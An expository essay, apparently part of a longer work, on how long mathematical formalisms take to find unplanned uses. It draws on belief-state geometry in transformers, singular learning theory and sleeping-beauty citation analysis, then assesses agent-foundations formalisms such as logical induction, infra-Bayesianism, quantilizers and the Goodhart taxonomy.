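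Suppose a source repeats a 0, a 1 and then the result of a coin flip, and an observer does not know at which point in the cycle it started. If the first two symbols are 01, the coin flip must come next. If they are 10, the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the observer should give even odds on the next symbol. But the symbol after that will certainly be 0 in the first case, and will be 0 only a quarter of the time in the second. To predict well, the observer therefore has to distinguish the two cases by tracking a probability for each point in the cycle. These probabilities make up the observer's belief state.

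Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, asked whether neural networks do this too. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict symbols from sources like the one above. One source has three hidden states, and the theory implies that its possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The researchers found the same fractal in the network's internal activity. A network trained on another source kept belief states distinct even though many of them imply the same odds for the next symbol, which was all it was trained to predict. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but not distances between next-symbol predictions (0.31).

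Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended this to six openly available language models that had not been trained on such sources. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 artificial sources and recovered the belief states from its activity with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer. When they replaced one belief state with another, the model's predictions shifted to match the new one. However, they had selected the sources. It also remains unclear whether the models use the extra information to predict anything beyond the next symbol. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) cautions that results from synthetic sequences need not hold for natural language.

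This was a real test, because the theory specified a complicated shape in advance and the networks might not have had it. But the formula for updating a belief state is Bayes's theorem, which engineers had applied to hidden states for decades. Computational mechanics added the idea of looking for the whole set of belief states. It is also debatable how unplanned the use was, since *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics*, from 2000, already discusses ties to machine learning. The delay from 1989 to 2024 is 35 years, but transformers did not exist for the first 28.

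Singular learning theory is a different case, because neural networks were part of its purpose from the start. Classical statistics assumes that different parameter settings give different models. This assumption fails in the small network a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx), where tanh is a fixed S-shaped curve, because changing b has no effect when a is 0. *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, a 1999 paper by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and one of the theory's founding papers, calculates how this affects the expected prediction error. If all four parameters mattered in the usual way, the error after n observations would be about 2/n. When the function to be learned is zero everywhere, it is only about 2/(3n), as if the network had one and a third parameters.

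In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved, as a result in pure geometry, that a change of coordinates can always smooth out the points where a surface crosses itself or comes to a sharp tip. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, explains that he needed this theorem because the best parameter settings of a network form a set with such points, where the usual approximations fail. His unplanned use of the theorem came 35 years after the proof, but Michael Atiyah had applied it to a problem in analysis by 1970.

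Singular learning theory could not be applied to large networks until there was a practical way to estimate its central quantity. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) supplied a version that applies near the parameters a network has reached. A low value means that many nearby settings perform almost as well, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as low effective complexity.

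Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, checked this kind of measurement against a mechanism they had identified independently. To find the parts of the language model Pythia-1B that match closing brackets to opening ones, they disabled parts and observed how the model's predictions changed. They then measured how tightly the data constrain the parameters of each of the 144 parts at 154 stages of training. Changes in a part's importance correlated with changes in the Fisher information, an older measure of how steeply errors rise as the parameters move (median correlation 0.51), but this was largely a trend across the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the theory's own quantity, was more specific to each part, but it did not follow the continued growth of parts already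 in the mechanism.

### Sleeping beauties

All these cases are famous or recent enough for someone to have noticed them. Starting from a large database of papers is less selective. In 2004 the Dutch researcher Anthony van Raan gave the name "sleeping beauty" to a paper that attracts little attention for years and then suddenly a great deal. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for such papers among 22 million from the natural and social sciences.

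Each paper gets a score that compares its citations per year with a straight line from the number in the year of publication to the number in the peak year. For each year up to the peak, the gap between the line and the actual number of citations is divided by the actual number (or by 1 if there were none). The score is the sum of the results. A paper with no citations for ten years and 20 in the next scores 90, and one with no citations for twenty years before the same peak scores 190. A paper whose citations rise by the same number each year scores 0. The paper "awakens" in the year when its citations are furthest from the line.

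Ke and colleagues found that scores range continuously from ordinary papers to sleeping beauties. Chance does not explain the high scores. When they reshuffled the citations in a physics database, while keeping them chronologically possible, the highest score was 30, whereas a real physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722. They also found that about 80% of the thousand highest-scoring papers got at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines.

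That last result suggests that late recognition often comes from outsiders, but a citation from an outsider doesn't show that a paper was put to an unplanned use. The paper with the second-highest score, a 1958 recipe for making graphite oxide, awoke in 2007, soon after physicists had isolated graphene. Chemists wanted graphite oxide as a cheap way to make graphene, so they were using the recipe for its original purpose. The awakening date can also come long after the first important use. Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum mechanics awoke in 1994 by this measure, but John Bell had based his theorem on it in 1964.

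### The cases that lists leave out

The 15 papers with the highest scores slept for between 46 and 101 years, but the score favors long sleep, so these figures don't show the typical delay. The table of famous formalisms has a different bias, because it cannot yet include a formalism from 1950 whose first unplanned use will take a century to appear. This may explain why the table's three formalisms from before 1900 all had delays of at least 58 years, while its three from after 1945 had delays of at most 23. Researchers may also now find new uses faster.

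A list of only the successes can make unplanned uses seem to appear sooner than they typically do, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers publish 100 formalisms in the same year, and each will eventually have an unplanned use. In every 20-year period, half of the formalisms still without such a use gain one. After ten years, 29 of the 100 have succeeded, and half of those 29 took less than about 4.6 years. A historian who listed only those 29 would conclude that new uses typically take four or five years, when the median for all 100 is 20.

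The remedy is to choose formalisms by publication date and include those that have not yet found an unplanned use. Medical researchers do the same when they estimate survival times while some patients are still alive. Ke and colleagues did this only in part, because they left out papers with no citations, about 36% of the 35 million in their database. Many of these are probably worthless, but some may still be recognized later.

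### What silence shows

Someone assessing a young formalism wants to know how much its lack of unplanned uses counts against it. Keep the half-life of 20 years for fertile formalisms, and suppose that infertile ones never find a new use. The chance that a fertile one shows nothing in its first ten years is

2^(−10/20) ≈ 0.71.

Silence is therefore the most likely result even if the formalism is fertile. If the probability that it is fertile was 50% at the start, ten years of silence multiply the odds by 0.71 and reduce the probability to 41%. (Allowing infertile formalisms a 10% chance of a lucky use in that time weakens the evidence further, and the answer becomes 44%.)

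If the half-life were 5 years, ten years without an unplanned use would be much stronger evidence that a formalism is not fertile. A fertile formalism would have only a 25% chance of going that long without one, so the probability that the formalism is fertile would fall from 50% to 20%. The next table continues both calculations.

| Years without an unplanned use | Probability of fertility, 20-year half-life | Probability of fertility, 5-year half-life |
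|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46% | 33% |
| 10 | 41% | 20% |
| 20 | 33% | 6% |
| 40 | 20% | 0.4% |

Nobody knows the true half-life for mathematical formalisms, and it must depend on how many people are looking. Suppose the half-life is 20 years when 100 outsiders are trying a formalism on their own problems, which amounts to 2,000 person-years of work. If only ten people try it, ten years without an unplanned use represent 100 person-years. A fertile formalism would still have no unplanned use 97% of the time, so the probability that the formalism is fertile would only fall from 50% to 49%. If 400 people try it, ten years represent 4,000 person-years, and the probability falls to 20%, just as it does with a 5-year half-life. This assumes that people work independently and are equally likely to succeed, but ten students of one professor would probably try a narrower range of problems than ten strangers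 in different fields.

The calculation also assumes that a fertile formalism's chances stay the same every year. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, reports that the longer a paper has slept deeply, the less likely it is to awaken. But this could happen even if no individual paper's chances changed, because papers that will never awaken make up a growing share of those still asleep. With a 5-year half-life, a fertile formalism has a 13% chance of finding a use in any year. If half of all formalisms are fertile, the chance for the whole group is 6.5% in the first year. After ten years, only a fifth of the formalisms still without a use are fertile, so the chance for that group is 2.6%.

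New technology can also make unplanned uses of an old formalism more likely, as transformers did for computational mechanics. In such cases, a long period without unplanned uses is weaker evidence against the formalism, because for most of that time there was nothing to apply it to.

People who build formalisms to make advanced AI safe may not have time to wait for better evidence. Forecasts of when such AI will arrive range from a few years to several decades. If it is 30 years away and the half-life is 20 years, a fertile formalism has a 65% chance of showing an unplanned use in that time, so not seeing one would be some evidence that the formalism isn't fertile. If it is only five years away, the chance is 16%, and waiting would most likely leave everyone about as uncertain as before. Getting four times as many outsiders to try the formalism would raise that chance to 50%, provided they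 did not need most of the five years to learn it.

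## Agent foundations: formalisms for uncertainty, causation and optimization

Agent theorists have published formalisms for reasoning about unproved mathematical statements, working out what causes what, and limiting the damage when an agent pursues a badly chosen goal. Some of the papers that cite the best-known formalisms mention them only in passing, and several of the papers that use a definition or theorem from them are by the same researchers who created them.

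### Logical induction

Probability theory describes how to be uncertain about a coin toss, but not about arithmetic. By its rules, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) wanted a standard of good reasoning for people and machines that have not yet worked out all the consequences of what they know.

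"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Every day the reasoner sets prices and must buy or sell shares at those prices when traders want to trade. Meanwhile, a separate process, such as a program that searches for proofs, slowly publishes theorems. Each trader is a program whose running time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

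Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader is never down more than $4.50 and is up $50 by day 100. Garrabrant and colleagues value shares in unsettled statements by considering every way of calling statements true or false that is logically compatible with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all these possibilities, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits. The main theorem is that an algorithm can produce such a market for any process that publishes theorems.

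Traders can make money without knowing which statements are true. Suppose somebody has proved that at least one of two statements holds, but nobody can prove either separately. If shares in the two statements cost 20 and 30 cents, ten of each cost $5 and are certain to be worth at least $10.

A market that prices every statement must also price statements about itself, such as "The price of this statement today is below 50 cents." If the price is 49 cents, the statement is true and everyone should buy, but at 50 cents it is false and everyone should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the contradiction by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must therefore do neither at some price in between. A fixed-point theorem, of the kind Nash used to prove that equilibria exist, then shows that some set of prices leaves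 the traders as a group with essentially nothing to gain.

Many other properties can be proved by showing how a trader could profit if the market lacked them. If a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents each time while risking no more than 40, so prices must settle down. Similarly, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. As n grows, the price of "On input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" must still get close to $1 by day n, even if running the program on n takes far longer than n days.

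Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people had wanted in such a reasoner. They designed their method to have only two of them, that a computer can carry it out and that nobody can exploit it in practice, and then proved that ten more follow. This is the kind of fruitfulness Frege wanted from a definition. The result is a little less surprising than it sounds, because the criterion requires that no efficient trader can exploit the market, so any flaw that such a trader can detect and bet on without limit has to disappear. All ten properties were also part of the original problem, so none of them is an unplanned use.

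The method is far too slow to run, and most of its guarantees hold only in the limit. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), co-written by Andrew Critch, one of the method's inventors, adds that the theory gives neither an upper bound on what a reasoner with limited computing power can achieve nor an effective estimate of how much computation a task will need.

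The inventors mentioned most of the possible uses themselves. They expected logical inductors to replace the all-knowing reasoners in models from game theory and economics, and pointed out that the same market could learn to predict images from a webcam. An economist who used an inductor in a model would therefore be applying it in a way the inventors had predicted.

### Bounded rationality and the philosophers

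Logical induction concerns beliefs, but an agent also has to act. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) considers an agent that faces a sequence of decisions. In one example, option A always pays ½, while option B pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses A, and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent chooses, the other pays more, so no agent can both know everything, including its own choice, and choose the option it knows pays more.

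Their agent considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent also estimates the reward it will get. They call it rational if, on average and in the long run, its estimates don't exceed what it receives. In addition, if some hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must have tested that hypothesis and found that the rewards fell further and further short of what was promised.

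In the example, choosing A always pays at least ½, so under these conditions the agent can reject the hypothesis "Choose A and expect ½" only finitely many times. From some point on, the agent must expect at least ½, and by the first condition it must receive at least ½ on average. Option B pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must choose A nearly all the time.

To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids by promising a reward, up to the limit of its current wealth. The winner pays its bid and keeps whatever reward its recommendation earns, so hypotheses that bid too high lose wealth. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance that adds up without limit over time, so even an unlucky one gets further chances.

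They then prove that two of these agents playing against each other can settle on any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee alone. This includes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They prove only that this can happen, not that it usually will.

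Oesterheld and colleagues describe their work as partly inspired by logical induction. In both theories, many efficient programs compete with limited funds and lose money when they are wrong. But the paper's proofs use none of the theorems about logical inductors. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that an agent cannot simply maximise expected reward using an inductor's probabilities, because it would need to know the consequences of actions it does not take. This problem is related to the 0/0 problem, and it goes away only if the agent sometimes acts at random.

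Logical induction thus gave Abram Demski and his two co-authors an approach, which is more than a passing citation but less than structural transfer. Its inventors had hoped for better models of agents with limited computing power, so this kind of use was intended. The use was also only partly independent, since Demski worked at the same institute as the inventors, though his co-authors were at Carnegie Mellon University.

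It is easier to find philosophers of probability whose work led to logical induction than ones who have used it. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had argued that rational people avoid "Dutch books", sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. In 1967 Ian Hacking asked for a weaker requirement that people who are not logically omniscient could meet, and Leonard Savage raised the problem of betting on a remote digit of π. The logical induction criterion is a weaker Dutch book requirement of the sort Hacking wanted, so a philosopher who used it to answer him would be using it for its original purpose.

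Philosophers had a chance to notice the work. Its inventors published a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), at a conference on rationality and knowledge that philosophers and economists also attend. Five years later, Rice and Manheim found that no neighbouring discipline had embraced the work.

### Finite factored sets

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) wanted to infer the order of events from data about which variables are independent. Pearl's networks use arrows, whereas Garrabrant splits a set of possibilities into factors. For example, a pack of cards has the factors rank and suit, and each combination of rank and suit identifies exactly one card.

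The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Whether a card is red depends only on its suit, but whether it is the queen of spades depends on both its suit and its rank. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factors, and one comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. Garrabrant proved that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution in which the factors are independent. The full theorem also covers independence given a third variable.

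Suppose a sender transmits a binary digit, X, which is 1 in 20% of cases. Noise makes the received digit, Y, differ from X 10% of the time. Somebody who finds records of both digits without knowing which came first cannot settle the order from a diagram of X and Y alone, because an arrow in either direction would fit the data.

Let Z record whether the two digits differ. They differ 10% of the time whatever X is, so Z is independent of X. But Z is not independent of Y, because the digits differ in about 31% of the cases where Y is 1 and only 3% of the cases where Y is 0. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in the history of X must belong to the history of Y or of Z. If X and Z are independent because their histories share no factors, the history of X lies within that of Y. By the same reasoning, the history of Y also contains that of Z. Y therefore depends on every factor that X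 does and on at least one more, so X came first.

The argument assumes that the independence is not a coincidence. If X were a fair coin toss, Y would be independent of Z too, and the data would not favour either order. Existing tools from causal inference could also have solved this example. In 2010, Jonas Peters, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf published a method for discrete data that tests in which direction the noise is independent of the supposed cause, and it gives the same answer here.

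In 2024 Garrabrant and five colleagues extended the idea in what they called factored space models. They proved a theorem that includes the main result about Pearl's diagrams as a special case and also covers variables that completely determine one another, which cause problems for the diagrams. This is a real advance within causal inference and good evidence that the formalism is developing. It is no evidence of an unplanned use, because Garrabrant invented the formalism and causal inference was its subject from the start.

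### Infra-Bayesianism

Bayesian learning works best when the agent's hypotheses include the truth, a condition called a grain of truth. An agent can seldom meet this condition when it is surrounded by other agents as complicated as itself. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism, which allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

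Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each action by the worst of them. Suppose slot machine A always pays 50 cents, while machine B pays an average of between 40 and 90 cents, depending on somebody whose behaviour the agent cannot predict. The agent chooses A because B guarantees an average of only 40 cents.

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) is about how well an agent can do when it has to learn these ranges by playing. The agent's regret after T rounds is the difference between T times the best available guarantee and what it earned. Kosoy showed that for a large class of problems, the agent can keep its regret to at most a constant times √T. If the constant is 1, that is at most 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 per round after a million. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider range of repeated decisions.

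None of this showed whether a computer could find the right moves quickly. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a special case in which it can. Their simplest method plays the same option for a block of n rounds and averages the results, which reduces the noise to about 1/√n. If the average falls outside the set of outcomes the method considers possible, it enlarges that set. This happens only about log n times, so the method wastes few blocks, and the regret over T rounds is roughly n + T/√n. For a million rounds, blocks of 10,000 make both terms 10,000. A more refined method reduces the regret to about √T. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small extensions of the problem are NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast way to solve them and most experts doubt that one exists.

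These are precise theorems in ordinary learning theory, and the framework includes a standard problem, stochastic linear bandits, as a special case. But Kosoy helped create infra-Bayesianism, and Kosoy and Pathak present the work as a small step towards AI alignment, so this is an intended use of the formalism. Sets of probability distributions are also much older than infra-Bayesianism. Isaac Levi and Peter Walley developed theories of them in the twentieth century, and these bandit problems need little from infra-Bayesianism beyond these sets.

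The more distinctive part of infra-Bayesianism is its rule for learning from observations. Suppose an agent would have won $4 if a coin had landed tails, but it landed heads. An ordinary Bayesian ignores the $4 after the toss. An infra-Bayesian adds each distribution's expected winnings from tails to that distribution's score. A distribution that gave tails a 90% probability gets $3.60, and one that gave it 10% gets $0.40. Without these additions, a different distribution might become the worst one after the toss, and the agent would abandon a plan it had good reason to make beforehand.

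*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses this rule and calls it the first implementation for learning by trial and error. The agent handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. In a test with the kind of uncertainty the theory covers, its worst-case regret was lower than that of conventional agents. It also made the better choice in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1,000 behind.

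This team did not invent infra-Bayesianism, and it used the definitions in full. But it worked in a training programme for AI safety researchers and chose problems that the formalism was designed to handle. An agent built to maximise its worst-case result should do well when it is scored on that result, so the experiment mainly shows that people can build such an agent.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a safer alternative to agents that always choose the action with the highest score. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as what a human might do in the same situation. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities.

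If q is 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. So if one trusted action in 100,000 is disastrous, the quantilizer chooses a disastrous action at most one time in 1,000, even if a faulty score ranks every disaster at the top. A maximiser with the same faulty score would choose a disaster every time. For any kind of harm, the expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm under the trusted distribution.

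The guarantee applies to one choice. After 1,000 independent choices, each with a 1 in 1,000 risk, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. Demski and Garrabrant also ask where a trusted distribution would come from.

Other researchers have worked with the definition itself. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. It defines a quantilising agent for that setting, with a fixed threshold for acceptable rewards, and considers whether an agent could learn to set the threshold itself. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) restates the definition as an explicit formula that needs no arbitrary rule for breaking ties, and proves results about it as part of a theory of when agents seek power. Both papers make substantial use of the definition, but they concern Taylor's own subject,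 the safety of agents with flawed goals.

Even for that purpose, the general approach has lost favour at Google DeepMind, at least. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an account of its safety research, the company does not expect agents that optimise less strongly to be worthwhile, because the restriction makes them worse at everything they do.

Developers of language models often use a similar procedure for a different reason. They generate n answers and keep the one that scores best. The chance that this answer is disastrous is no more than the chance that at least one of the n is, which is at most n times the chance for a single answer. Choosing the best of 100 therefore has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q at 1%. But picking the best of several attempts is an old and obvious idea that didn't come from Taylor, so this isn't an impressive unplanned use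 of quantilizers.

### The variants of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 paper distinguishes four ways in which pursuing a measure can defeat the goal behind it. In the regressional variant, the measure is the goal plus noise. If a test reflects skill and luck equally, applicants who score 20 points above the mean will, on average, be only 10 points above it in skill. In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down at the extremes, as when a vitamin that is good for people in small doses poisons them in large ones.

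The causal variant occurs when people change the measure in a way that does not affect the goal, such as by turning a barometer's needle to improve the weather. In the adversarial variant, somebody else exploits the measure. For instance, website owners bought links when search engines ranked pages by the number of links to them. Demski and Garrabrant think the variants tend to appear in order as optimisation becomes more powerful, starting with the regressional one and ending with the adversarial one.

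Manheim and Garrabrant give simple mathematical models of the variants, but their main contribution is the classification. Because their paper has no central theorem for others to use, it is particularly easy to mistake citations of it for applications. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) mentions the paper in one sentence, in a list of related work, and adds that none of the listed papers directly addresses its own question. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes all four variants carefully, then presents case studies of harmful metrics and its own framework for reducing the harm.

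Mathematicians have made progress on Goodhart's law using other distinctions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps between measure and goal are. If such gaps are fairly common, most of the highest-scoring options will have them. This result shows more precisely when noise in a measure is dangerous, but it does not need the four categories. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) lists the taxonomy among its references, though its title follows El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms.

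Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that they hoped their work on Goodhart's law would help people understand failures in economic regulation and public policy as well as in machine learning, so using it in economics or policy would not go beyond its original purpose. The law itself came from the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy.

### The record so far

| Formalism | Stated purpose | Later work involving its makers | Work by others | Unplanned use |
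|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction (2016) | Probabilities for unproved mathematics | Shorter conference version | Theory of bounded rationality, which took the approach but no theorem | None known |
| Finite factored sets (2021) | Inferring the order of events | Factored space models | None known | None known |
| Infra-Bayesianism (2020) | Learning when no hypothesis is wholly true | Theorems about bandits and other repeated decisions | A small working agent | None known |
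| Quantilizers (2016) | Limiting the harm from a flawed goal | Discussion in *Embedded Agency*, by colleagues at the same institute | Definition adapted in two theories about unsafe agents | None known |
| Goodhart taxonomy (2018) | Distinguishing the ways measures fail | Summary in *Embedded Agency* | Mostly descriptions and passing citations | None known |

"None known" is weaker evidence in some rows than in others. Later work on several of these ideas uses different names, so it is easy to miss. Imprecise bandits became robust bandits, finite factored sets led to factored space models, and Oesterheld and colleagues call logical inductors "Garrabrant inductors". Most AI papers are also free online and easy to search, whereas a philosopher might use logical induction in a book chapter that is harder to find. We can't conclude much about the use of these ideas in philosophy, or of the Goodhart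 taxonomy outside AI, without searching those fields' journals.

The small size of the field matters most for difficult formalisms such as infra-Bayesianism, which an outsider would need months to learn. The Goodhart taxonomy takes only an afternoon, and people in many fields worry about a measure they use. If a thorough search found that they too had only described the four variants, that would be much stronger evidence against the taxonomy than the same result would be against infra-Bayesianism.
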